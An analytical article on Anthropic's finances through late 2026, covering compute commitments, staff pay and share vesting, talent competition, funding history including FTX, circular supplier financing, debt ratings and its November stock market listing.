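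This is good evidence about 2027 but much weaker evidence about 2030. A shortage today reflects orders the industry placed a year or two ago, when it expected less demand. All the large labs have since ordered more. Amodei's rough figures for industry-wide construction were 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026, 30 to 40 in 2027, about 100 in 2028 and perhaps 300 in 2029. If companies build anything like that, demand will have to roughly triple every year for the shortage to last.

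Prices could fall well before demand does. OpenAI has cut prices on its cheaper models and told investors that it may cut them again, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. If Anthropic had to match such cuts, it could sell all its compute and still earn too little to pay for it. More efficient models would protect its margin on each task, but because each task would use less compute, Anthropic would need even more customers to fill the capacity it has ordered.

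Anthropic has warned investors that new hardware may arrive before the revenue to support it. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, expects the company to return to profit within a quarter or two and then slip back into losses. Such losses would be normal in Amodei's account of the industry, in which a lab's profit depends on how well it guessed demand a year or two earlier. With $249 billion in hand, Anthropic could absorb one bad guess of the size it has made so far. It would be in much more danger if, after a good year, it ordered compute on the scale Amodei refused to consider in January.

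## Payroll, shares and the competition for researchers

Staff cost a frontier lab much less than compute does. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on staff, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, and $9.863 billion on compute. About $1.1 billion of the staff bill was stock-based pay, which leaves roughly $600 million in cash, about a sixteenth of the compute bill. A lab in trouble can also cut its payroll within months, while most of Anthropic's compute contracts run for years.

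Compute is a far larger threat to Anthropic's solvency than payroll. At the third-quarter rate, cash payroll is about $2.4 billion a year, compared with $69.8 billion of compute and infrastructure spending due in the twelve months from September. Even if Anthropic had to replace its stock-based pay with cash, staff would cost about $6.8 billion a year, about a tenth of the compute and infrastructure spending.

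Payroll could still seriously harm a lab indirectly. A lab that pays in shares needs its staff to believe that the shares will hold their value. If they stop believing this, the lab may lose the researchers who would build its next model.

### Headcount and pay

Anthropic grew from about 300 people to 950 in less than a year, and then Amodei slowed hiring. Contrary Research quotes him as saying in November 2024 that "talent density beats talent mass". Hiring later picked up again, and by 30 September 2026 Anthropic had 5,300 employees, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*.

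Revenue grew much faster than headcount, so staff costs fell to about 10% of revenue in the third quarter, compared with 14% over the first nine months. In 2025, stock-based pay alone had been 26% of revenue.

The third-quarter bill works out at about $322,000 per employee, roughly $115,000 of it in cash, including bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes. Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that Anthropic was advertising base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 a year for staff software engineers, a senior grade.

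Stock-based pay was larger relative to sales at OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million for each of roughly 4,000 employees and would equal about 46% of the year's revenue. That average implies a total of about $6 billion, which matches that share of the $13.07 billion of revenue in OpenAI's leaked accounts. But OpenAI paid Microsoft, its largest compute supplier, well over twice as much as it spent on stock-based pay.

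Some of the cost of getting work done has also moved from payroll to compute. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports that since April 2026 Anthropic's own use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, has exceeded its monthly cash payroll. The actual expense is lower, because serving Claude costs Anthropic only a fraction of what it charges. But internal use grew more than 250-fold between January and September, so the expense may not stay low.

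### Grants and vesting

Labs mostly use two kinds of share award. An option is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed on the day of the grant, so it pays off only if the share price rises above that. A restricted stock unit, or RSU, is a promise to give the employee a share for free once they meet certain conditions, usually staying for a set time. Meeting the conditions is called vesting. An employee who leaves normally forfeits whatever hasn't vested.

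Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, received 14 million options at $1.30 each when he joined in 2024. Financial Express reports that a quarter of them vested after one year, and the rest vest monthly over the following three years. By the end of 2025, about 5.8 million had vested. At the $83 a share that investors paid in the November listing, the full grant would be worth about $1.14 billion after the cost of exercising it. His salary in 2025 was $706,250.

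Most of Anthropic's restricted stock units (RSUs) vest over four years, but vesting also depended on the company's stock market listing. This condition spared staff an income tax bill on shares they had no market for. It also meant that Anthropic recorded no expense for RSUs up to 30 June 2026, because it didn't yet consider the listing probable, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. The $2.2 billion of stock-based pay it reported for the first half of the year came entirely from other awards.

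Anthropic still had $26.8 billion of stock-based pay to expense at that date, including $23.7 billion for RSUs, over an average of about 2.1 years. That implies initial RSU charges of around $11 billion a year, more than twice the third-quarter rate for all stock-based pay. Reported staff costs will therefore jump after the listing even without new hires.

Paying employees in shares saves cash because the company can issue new shares, though this shrinks existing shareholders' stakes. The company still owes payroll tax when RSUs vest, and if it withholds some of the shares to cover an employee's income tax, it has to pay that tax in cash.

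### Turning shares into money

Employees of a private company can't easily sell their shares, so the company may arrange a sale, often called a tender offer. Anthropic bought back shares in 2025 at a valuation of $61.5 billion. According to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*, people with at least two years at the company could sell up to a fifth of their shares, with a limit of $2 million each. In April 2026, current and former staff and other selected holders sold about 180 million shares for $4.66 billion, or $25.91 each. At the November price, the same shares would have sold for $14.9 billion.

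A lab can buy back employees' shares with its own cash, or it can save that cash by letting employees sell to outside investors. Either way, it can offer staff some of the liquidity of Meta or Google shares, which employees can sell on any trading day.

After a listing, shares trade on a public market, but insiders usually sign a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a fixed period, which prevents a rush of sales from driving down the price. Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the annual results in early 2027. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* puts the first-day maximum at 316 million shares, about a third of the 980 million in the offering.

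The seven founders have a longer lock-up, of up to a year, although they can sell part of their holdings after about six months. They also sold some shares in the listing. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, each planned to sell 3,378,378 shares. At the final price, each founder's shares were worth about $280 million.

Once the two early windows close, most staff will be able to sell only under a written plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. US rules require at least 30 days between making such a plan and selling. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that Anthropic is requiring 60 for many employees. Teresa Greenip, a wealth manager who advises Anthropic staff, said companies have usually reserved this rule for senior people, and that extending it to other staff makes it easier for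 executives to discuss sensitive information with them.

An employee who hears that Anthropic is about to withdraw a model for safety reasons therefore can't rush to sell first, and will probably share in the loss if the price falls.

### When the share price halves

Suppose a lab hires an engineer on a salary of $350,000 with 10,000 RSUs that vest evenly over four years. The share price is $80, so the grant is worth $800,000, or $200,000 a year. After one year the engineer has received 2,500 shares and has 7,500 left to vest. The table shows the engineer's position at three possible share prices from then on.

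| Share price | Value of 7,500 unvested shares | Pay per year, with salary | Needed to restore the original pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $240 | $1,800,000 | $950,000 | nothing |
| $80 | $600,000 | $550,000 | nothing |
| $40 | $300,000 | $450,000 | 7,500 more shares, or $100,000 a year in cash |

If the price triples, the engineer earns far more than the lab agreed to pay, and the lab spends no extra cash. A rival would have to offer $1.8 million just to make up for the shares lost by leaving. If the price halves, the lab must double the number of unvested shares or start paying cash. New hires also become more expensive, because a grant worth $800,000 now takes 20,000 shares.

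An engineer whose options have an exercise price of $80 would be worse off. If the share price halved to $40, those options would have no immediate value, so a rival hiring the engineer would not need to compensate for their loss. Early employees are much better protected. Anthropic's outstanding options had an average exercise price of $2.89, so most would still be very valuable after the same fall.

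If all 5,300 of Anthropic's employees were in the engineer's position, making up the difference would cost $530 million a year in cash, or about 40 million shares, roughly 0.2% of the company. Anthropic could afford either. A small lab with no revenue might be unable to afford either, because the same news that halved its share price would make it hard to raise more money. It would have to pay staff out of its remaining cash, which would then run out sooner, or give them more of the shares they had just lost confidence in.

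### The bidding since 2025

In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told Meta employees that Altman was exaggerating how common such offers were. The same month, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Annual Revenue Reportedly Reaches $4 Billion*.

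A $100 million bonus would be about a sixth of Anthropic's cash payroll for the third quarter of 2026. The greater expense comes if colleagues ask for the same treatment, since a lab that matches one $10 million offer and then has to do the same for a hundred other people spends about $1 billion. Amodei said in July 2025 that Anthropic wouldn't break its pay scale to match individual offers, because that would be unfair to equally skilled people whom Meta hadn't happened to approach.

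OpenAI did more to compete on pay. It gave many of its researchers and engineers special bonuses in August 2025, and in December it dropped a rule that new employees had to work six months before any of their shares vested. It also reopened a scheme that lets staff give vested shares to charity. According to Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025), it did so about 18 months late, and the delay had caused tension because Anthropic was matching its own employees' donations.

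Anthropic's customers also competed for its staff. In July 2025 Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor and was one of Anthropic's largest customers, hired Boris Cherny and Cat Wu, two leaders of Claude Code. Both returned to Anthropic about two weeks later.

The small labs lost some of their top leaders. Daniel Gross, chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, a lab founded solely to build safe superintelligent AI, left in June 2025 and joined Meta. Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up led by former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, lost co-founder Andrew Tulloch to Meta that October. Two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

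Investors had valued both labs in the billions of dollars when the labs had little or no revenue, largely because of who worked there. A departure that would inconvenience Anthropic could undermine such a lab's next fundraising round, so competition for staff may be as dangerous to it as the cost of compute.

### Whether mission lets a lab pay less

Anthropic tells investors that its mission gives it an advantage in hiring, and warns them that drifting from that mission could damage its culture, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. If Anthropic is right about hiring, a safety-focused lab might be able to pay less than its rivals for the same people, or keep them longer for the same pay.

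There is little sign that Anthropic's staff accept lower salaries because of its mission. PYMNTS reports figures from 2025 visa filings, in which employers have to state what they will pay. Anthropic paid 14 technical staff between $300,000 and $690,000, OpenAI paid 29 between $200,000 and $530,000, and Thinking Machines Lab paid four between $450,000 and $500,000. Anthropic's range was higher than OpenAI's at both ends, the opposite of what you would expect if staff accepted less pay for the mission. However, the samples are tiny and may cover different jobs, and the figures leave out shares.

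The evidence on retention is more favourable to Anthropic. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks technology careers, reported in May 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way.

Anthropic's mission may explain part of its gap with OpenAI, but Google DeepMind did almost as well even though safety was not its founding purpose. The Anthropic figure is also based on people who joined by early 2023, when the company was very small, and it predates Meta's largest offers.

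Since then, Anthropic's staff have gained a very strong financial reason to stay. On 30 June 2026, their outstanding options were worth $98.2 billion more than their exercise price, and unvested options accounted for $48.1 billion of that. High retention in 2026 would therefore be poor evidence of devotion to safety. A better test would be whether people stay after the share price has fallen and a rival has offered more.

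### Shares and judgement

The shares that keep researchers at a lab also give them a reason to want it to grow. Suppose a six-month delay to a model would lower the share price by 10%. The engineer in the example, who has $600,000 of unvested shares, would lose $60,000. An early employee with $20 million would lose $2 million. Someone in that position might want to make the right decision and still slightly overrate the arguments for release.

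Anthropic's leaders are evidently worried about this. Fore relays an Axios report that the company asks candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. One candidate admitted to answering "no, I would not be happy if the stock went to 0". The question is a weak filter, since anyone who wants the job can guess the better answer and give it without sacrificing anything. Accepting lower pay would be a more convincing sign of commitment, but Anthropic doesn't ask for that.

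Promising to give the shares away is another possible remedy. All seven founders have pledged 80% of their Anthropic equity to philanthropy. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values the pledge at $112 billion at the listing price, which implies that each founder would give away about $16 billion and keep about $4 billion. That is slightly more than each founder's entire fortune in January, which an estimate cited by Fortune (2026) put at $3.7 billion. The pledges are also voluntary and revocable.

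About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation scheme, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each pledged by newer staff. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites TechCrunch's estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion and that the company might add $53 billion. Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares, about 3% of the company, for the scheme. Because the match is made in shares, it costs shareholders a good deal but uses almost no cash.

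Employees who pledge shares to charity have less personal wealth at stake, but they still have an interest in a high share price. A long-serving employee who has 10,000 shares at $80 and pledges half of them keeps $400,000 in shares, while charities will receive 20,000 shares with the match, worth $1.6 million. If the price halves, the employee loses $200,000 instead of the $400,000 they would have lost without the pledge, but the charities lose $800,000. An employee who cares more about the charities than about personal wealth may therefore have a stronger reason to want Anthropic to grow after pledging.

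That pull could be strongest among the staff most concerned about safety, because TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the money will go to AI safety research and to groups connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources. These employees could come to see rapid growth as a way to pay for safety. They might be right, but as shareholders they would also have a financial interest in believing it.

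Staff can also act against their financial interest. According to NDTV, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, before his shares had vested, and warned that AI could kill all humans. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose vested shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI abandoned the policy after the press reported it, and said it would not take back anyone's vested shares.

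Employees who resign lose their unvested shares, which makes leaving expensive. If the lab also threatens to take their vested shares for speaking out after they resign, that could keep the public from learning why they left.

Resignations also hurt safety, because the people most willing to give up money over a risk are probably the ones a lab most needs when it decides whether to release a model. Some of them stay and speak out. The State of AI points out that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, has publicly discussed extreme risks under his own name, so a prospectus that played them down would contradict one of the company's senior scientists.

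Anthropic's employees also hold special shares with votes on a few matters, but their greatest influence probably comes from being hard to replace. They may not necessarily use that influence to make the company more cautious. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board brought back Altman, while they were waiting to sell shares through a company-arranged deal.

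The listing may make dissent easier for early employees and harder for recent ones. An early employee with millions of dollars in vested shares can resign and remain rich, especially after the lock-up ends in 2027. A recruit who joined at $83 a share still has to earn most of a four-year grant, and would probably lose money on it if Anthropic slowed down.

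## Where the money comes from and what each source asks for

Anthropic can pay its staff in shares because investors keep buying its shares for cash. According to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, it had raised $141.1 billion by 30 June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it had used up less than a tenth of its investors' money in five years.

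Its losses were larger than that. The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) attributes $113.2 billion of the deficit to revaluing notes and similar instruments. The remaining $19.7 billion is other losses, some of which used no cash. Most of the investors' money is therefore a reserve, which helps persuade suppliers to build data centres for a company whose orders far exceed its sales.

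### Anthropic's funding from 2021 to 2026

Most of the dates, amounts and valuations below come from CNA's *Anthropic's path from AI startup to industry-defining IPO* (2026). Each valuation is what the whole company was worth at the price new investors paid, counting the money they put in.

| Date | Amount | Valuation | Lead or main investors | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | $124 million | not announced | Jaan Tallinn | first outside round |
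| April 2022 | $580 million | not announced | FTX | about $500 million from FTX, for non-voting shares |
| May 2023 | $450 million | not announced | Spark Capital | Google took part |
| September 2023 | up to $4 billion | none set | Amazon | convertible notes |
| October 2023 | up to $2 billion | none set | Google | paid in stages |
| November 2024 | $4 billion | none set | Amazon | convertible notes |
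| March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | Lightspeed | |
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | Iconiq, Fidelity, Lightspeed | all new shares |
| November 2025 | up to $15 billion | none set | Nvidia, Microsoft | Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | GIC, Coatue | |
| April 2026 | up to $40 billion | none set | Google | $30 billion of it depends on milestones |
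| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | many, including the chipmakers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix | includes $15 billion that cloud companies had already promised |
| November 2026 | $93.5 billion | about $1.1 trillion | the public | stock market listing at $83 a share |
| November 2026 | $26 billion | about $1.1 trillion | Nvidia, Google and five others | non-voting shares, no lock-up |

Some rows overlap because an investor may use a later round to pay money it had promised earlier. The two large private rounds of 2026 supplied two-thirds of the money Anthropic had raised by June.

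### Donations and investors who share the mission

A donor owns no part of the lab and expects no return, but may still ask for influence. In 2017, when OpenAI was a charity, the foundation Open Philanthropy granted it $30 million and received a seat on its board. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of spending, $30 million would pay for about seven hours of compute. OpenAI later set up a company because donations couldn't pay for the compute it wanted.

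Anthropic was a company from the start, and its first funding round was led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had spent years funding research on the dangers of AI. An investor like him can decide quickly and may accept an unusual governance structure that a pension fund would question. But the lab sells these early shares at a low price, so if their value rises, it can end up having given away more value per dollar raised than in any later round.

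Sympathetic investors are also few, and a frontier lab soon needs more money than even the rich ones have. Such investors supplied most of the money in Anthropic's first two rounds, which raised $704 million, or 0.5% of the company's total by June 2026. Those who kept their shares have done extremely well, so their record isn't evidence of whether they would have accepted a loss for safety.

### What happened when FTX failed

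FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, who supported effective altruism and considered AI a serious danger. It invested $500 million in Anthropic's 2022 round, by far the most of any investor, but received no voting rights.

In November 2022 FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits. The exchange was about $8 billion short because Bankman-Fried had spent customers' money on investments and other things. The Anthropic shares were valuable, but FTX couldn't have sold them in the few days before it filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

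Anthropic lost no cash when FTX collapsed. FTX had already paid for its shares, and a shareholder that gets into trouble can't demand its money back. The bankruptcy estate, which collects a failed company's assets to repay its creditors, took over the shares, but they carried no voting rights. Anthropic could no longer raise money from its largest backer, though, and for more than a year potential investors knew that the estate would have to sell a large block of shares. Even so, by the end of 2023 Anthropic had raised another $450 million and secured promises of up to $6 billion from Amazon and Google.

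FTX's estate sold its stake in two parts in 2024. Augment, a marketplace for shares in private companies, puts the stake at roughly 8% and the price at $884 million, but that price covered only about two-thirds of the shares. The largest buyer in that sale was an Abu Dhabi state fund. The estate sold the rest a few months later for about $450 million, so FTX's creditors got more than $1.3 billion from a $500 million investment. If the estate had kept the stake, it would have been worth about $33 billion at the listing price, even if later share issues had shrunk it from 8% to 3%.

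FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, did far more harm to the people it funded. It had promised grants to AI safety groups, among others, and its staff resigned that November, warning that many of the grants would never be paid. Some groups that had been paid faced demands to return the money. US bankruptcy law lets an estate recover certain past payments if the failed company got nothing of similar value in exchange. A grant can easily meet that condition, while a purchase of shares at a fair price does not.

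How much a funder's failure hurts a lab depends on what the funder still has to deliver. When FTX failed in 2022, Anthropic was not expecting anything more from it. Today Anthropic expects years of compute from Google and Amazon, plus money they have promised but not yet paid, so the failure of either would be much worse.

For Anthropic, FTX's failure only changed who owned some of its non-voting shares. If Anthropic had failed in 2022, FTX would have lost its $500 million, because shareholders are paid last when a company is wound up. Anthropic's staff would have lost their jobs, and its models might have been sold to the highest bidder to repay creditors.

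### Venture capital and sovereign wealth funds

By 2025 Anthropic needed more money than a small group of sympathetic people could provide. Venture capital funds pool other people's money, buy shares in young companies and usually have about ten years to return the proceeds. They need a chance to sell their shares, so a lab that takes their money more or less commits itself to a stock market listing or a sale. They usually buy preferred shares, whose holders get their money back before ordinary shareholders are paid if the company closes or is sold for a low price.

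Investors receive a share of the company in return for this money. If a lab raises an amount *A* at a valuation *V* that includes the new money, their share is *A* / *V*. Anthropic sold a 5.7% stake in March 2025, 7.1% that September, 7.9% in February 2026 and 6.7% in May. The May 2026 round raised almost 19 times as much as the March 2025 round for about the same share of the company.

If investors had valued Anthropic at a third of the $965 billion they did in May, it would have had to sell 20% of the company to raise the same $65 billion. A fast-growing lab can raise venture capital by selling a small stake. A struggling lab may have to sell a ruinously large one, or may be unable to raise the money at all, because no fund has to join the next round.

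In good times, a lab can raise money quickly. In September 2025 Anthropic set out to raise $5 billion, received offers of $25 billion and took $13 billion, according to 王's *Anthropic完成130億美元融資 估值近三倍跳至1830億美元*. Its two funding rounds in 2026 were three months apart.

Sovereign wealth funds invest the savings of a state. Qatar's fund joined Anthropic's September 2025 round, and Singapore's GIC helped lead the one in February 2026. These funds can make very large investments, and because they have no ten-year deadline, they can wait longer than venture capitalists. They buy the same shares at the same price, but they add political risk. The state may want data centres on its territory or early access to the technology, and the US government may object to a foreign owner. Anthropic's decision to accept money from the Gulf was also controversial among its staff.

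Many of these funds own shares in several AI companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* notes overlapping groups of sovereign funds and other institutions back Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX. If such a fund decided it owned too much AI, it would probably stop buying shares in all three, so a long list of backers gives a lab less protection than it seems to.

### Strategic investors

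A strategic investor is also a supplier, customer or competitor of the lab. Amazon put $8.0 billion into Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 through convertible notes, which are now converting into non-voting preferred shares, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Augment puts Amazon's total commitment at up to $33 billion, so up to $25 billion of that is more recent. Amazon and Google each held a stake worth more than $100 billion at the listing price, according to The Tech Portal.

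These companies can provide more money than almost anyone else, but much of it comes with conditions. In April 2026, Google committed up to $40 billion, paying $10 billion at once and making the rest depend on milestones (Nolan, 2026). A struggling lab may miss its milestones and lose the money just when it needs it.

Strategic investors have asked for few formal rights. They hold mainly Class N shares, which have no votes but generally turn into voting shares when sold to an outsider (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Court documents that the New York Times obtained in 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic, could not own more than 15% and had no board seat. Competition law is probably one reason these investors have asked for so little, since regulators would look harder at a cloud company that controlled a rival AI lab.

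Amazon and Google get business in return for their investment. Anthropic must buy at least $110 billion of compute from Amazon, more than three times the maximum Amazon has agreed to invest. In 2025, 47% of Anthropic's revenue also came through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, according to Reuters. PitchBook (2026) therefore warns that if either company pulled back, Anthropic would lose revenue and investment at the same time.

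### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, which uses the money to buy the supplier's products. In November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia announced that they would invest up to $5 billion and $10 billion respectively in Anthropic, which had committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud services, according to Investor.bg's *Anthropic планира листване още през 2026 г*. The table gives figures in billions of dollars, assuming that both companies invest the full amounts and that Microsoft spends half of what Anthropic pays it on Nvidia chips.

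| Step | Anthropic | Microsoft | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Nvidia buy shares in Anthropic | +15 | −5 | −10 |
| Anthropic pays Microsoft for compute | −30 | +30 | 0 |
| Microsoft buys chips from Nvidia | 0 | −15 | +15 |
| Change in cash | −15 | +10 | +5 |

Microsoft and Nvidia get back all the cash they invested and still own $15 billion of Anthropic shares. Together they report $45 billion of sales. But the investments cover only half of the cloud bill, and Anthropic must get the other $15 billion from customers or other investors. The table leaves out some of the suppliers' costs, such as electricity and chip manufacturing.

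Critics of these deals worry that they make demand look stronger than it is, and that everyone involved would suffer at once. If Anthropic's sales collapsed, its suppliers would lose a customer while their shares in it fell in value. The effect on their profits could be large. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) reports that Amazon raised the value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026. In a similar arrangement in the late 1990s, makers of telephone equipment lent their customers the money to buy it, then took heavy losses when many of those customers went bankrupt.

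Anthropic's accounts for 2026 don't fit this picture well. In the first nine months it had $33.2 billion of revenue and spent $18.8 billion on compute. Revenue from customers covered the compute and nearly all its other running costs, so it didn't need its suppliers' investments for those. The $26 billion of shares that seven suppliers bought in November equals less than 3% of the $900.9 billion Anthropic has committed to spend, according to Infobae's *Siete proveedores de Anthropic comprarán USD 26.000 millones de sus acciones* (2026). Shares also don't have to be repaid, unlike the telephone companies' loans.

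The criticism was much fairer in 2025, when Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute and had only $4.6 billion in revenue. It could become fair again after 2027 if sales stop growing while compute costs rise.

Guarantees put a supplier at greater risk than share purchases do. Broadcom can lose at most $1 billion on the Anthropic shares it bought in November, but its guarantees on chips leased to Anthropic come to about $72 billion. It would probably have to pay them when it was also selling fewer chips.

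### Debt and credit ratings

A lender asks for interest and repayment and gets no share of the lab's growth. Borrowing therefore doesn't reduce existing shareholders' stakes, but it makes bankruptcy more likely. Unhappy shareholders can only vote or sell, whereas lenders who miss out on a payment can seize whatever the lab pledged as security or try to force it into bankruptcy.

Until recently, Anthropic borrowed mostly from its suppliers. It can still issue another $77 billion of convertible notes to Amazon, Broadcom and Google, including its $42 billion arrangement with Broadcom, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026).

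Anthropic has also become an attractive customer for banks. In September 2026 a group led by Morgan Stanley gave it a $15 billion revolving credit facility, which works like an overdraft, up from a $2.5 billion credit line a year earlier. With an investment-grade credit rating, Anthropic would pay 0.75 to 1.25 percentage points above a benchmark rate. Part of the appeal for the banks was the prospect of fees from Anthropic's stock market listing, so a lab with no plans to list would have less to offer them. Mint's *Anthropic may expand credit line beyond $10 billion* reported that Anthropic asked the most active banks for about $1.25 billion each, and that several banks hoped lending would win them a role in the share sale.

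Anthropic's largest borrowings are indirect, through chip-leasing deals in which Broadcom guarantees the senior debt, which is repaid first. In the first such deal, worth $35 billion, the senior debt paid 5.75% interest and the junior debt, which depended on Anthropic's own ability to pay, yielded about 8.5%. In the later $63 billion deal, $18 billion of junior debt depends on Anthropic's lease payments and yields more than 10%, according to CoinGape's *Blackstone Warns Anthropic Could Receive High Junk Credit Rating Following IPO*. Junior lenders always charge more, but much of this difference is probably because they are relying on Anthropic instead of Broadcom.

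A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Ratings of BBB− or higher are investment grade, and lower ratings are speculative grade, or "junk". In June 2026 the agency KBRA gave Anthropic BB+, one notch below investment grade. Documents obtained by the Financial Times show that KBRA had figures for revenue and adjusted operating income but not for free cash flow. It relied partly on its own assumptions and used a risk score instead of a full financial model. The rating is therefore only rough evidence of how likely Anthropic is to repay, and it came before Anthropic had revealed all of its compute commitments.

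Ratings from Moody's, S&P and Fitch will matter more. Bond fund managers expect them to give Anthropic a double-B rating too, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (2026). Many insurers and pension funds can't buy junk bonds. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Potential Bond Issues May Be Rated Junk Despite $1.1 Trillion Valuation* puts the US junk market at about $1.7 trillion and the investment-grade market at $8.6 trillion. If Anthropic borrowed $100 billion by selling bonds, they would equal about 6% of the junk market or just over 1% of the investment-grade market.

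Tony Trzcinka, who manages investment-grade bonds at Impax Asset Management, thinks Anthropic's present balance sheet deserves an investment-grade rating, but he expects rating agencies to hesitate over its commitments, short history and circular dealings with suppliers. Craig Manchuck of Osterweis Capital Management said investors would view any Anthropic debt "with a suspicious eye". Anthropic owes very little today. The problem is that it must also pay its take-or-pay contracts, which don't appear as loans in its accounts, so bondholders would be competing with suppliers for the same cash.

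Asianet Newsable's *Dario Amodei Says Anthropic Hopes To Achieve Investment-Grade Rating* reports that Amodei told CNBC the commitments "don't seem so large" beside Anthropic's cash and annual revenue. That is a fair answer for the next year or two, but a buyer of ten-year bonds also has to think about the early 2030s. Amodei gave no date for steady profits or an investment-grade rating.

### The November listing

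A stock market listing is slow to arrange, so a lab that is about to run out of cash can't rely on one. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had sent regulators a confidential draft of its prospectus, and trading began on 19 November, nearly six months later.

In early November Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Strong demand let it sell about 980 million at $83, which raised $81.3 billion. Existing holders were selling 23,648,646 of the shares, exactly seven times the number each of the seven founders planned to sell, so the founders appear to have been the only holders selling. They received about $2.0 billion, and the company received about $79.4 billion before fees. The banks that ran the sale then used their option to buy more shares, which raised the total to $93.5 billion, according to finanzen.at's *Prediction* (2026).

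Seven suppliers bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price in a private placement, a sale to chosen buyers outside the public offering. Nvidia and Google took $10 billion each, AMD $2.5 billion, Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft $1 billion each, and the chipmaker TSMC's investment arm $500 million. Some of these purchases came from earlier agreements. According to Infobae, Google was using up an option it had held since March, and AMD's purchase counted towards a $5 billion commitment that came with a July deal to sell servers to Anthropic. The seven have no lock-up, so they could sell before many earlier investors.

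At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including options and other shares it may still have to issue. In early October there had been talk of a $2 trillion valuation. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might pay less because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against its stated mission. The lower price is poor evidence for this, since third-quarter growth had also slowed and AI shares in general had fallen.

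The shares opened at $111.50. Selling all 980 million at that price would have raised another $28 billion for Anthropic. Within four trading days the price had fallen below $83, and it reached a low of $73.85. Finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy at $121?* (2026) reports that the shares then recovered to close just above $121 on 3 December, and attributes part of the recovery to Jensen Huang's return as Nvidia's chief executive. On 4 December they traded at $126, about 52% above the offer price, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%*. Analysts' valuations range from $90 a share at HSBC to $300 at Arete Research.

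These price movements affect Anthropic's next share sale, but not the cash it has already received. To raise another $30 billion, it would have to issue about 406 million shares at the November low, but only 238 million at $126.

### What a listing allows and what it requires

A listed company can sell new shares much faster than it could arrange its first listing. After about a year of regular reporting, US rules let it register shares in advance and sell them within days when the price is good. It can also buy other companies with its shares, because the sellers can see what the shares are worth and turn them into cash. A public share price also makes it easier to issue convertible bonds to ordinary investors.

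It also gains index funds as buyers. These funds hold the companies in a stock market index, whatever the fund managers think of them. MSCI's decision to add Anthropic to its global indexes should lead such funds to buy its shares, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*. Index funds ask for no special terms, but their money goes to existing shareholders unless the company is issuing new shares.

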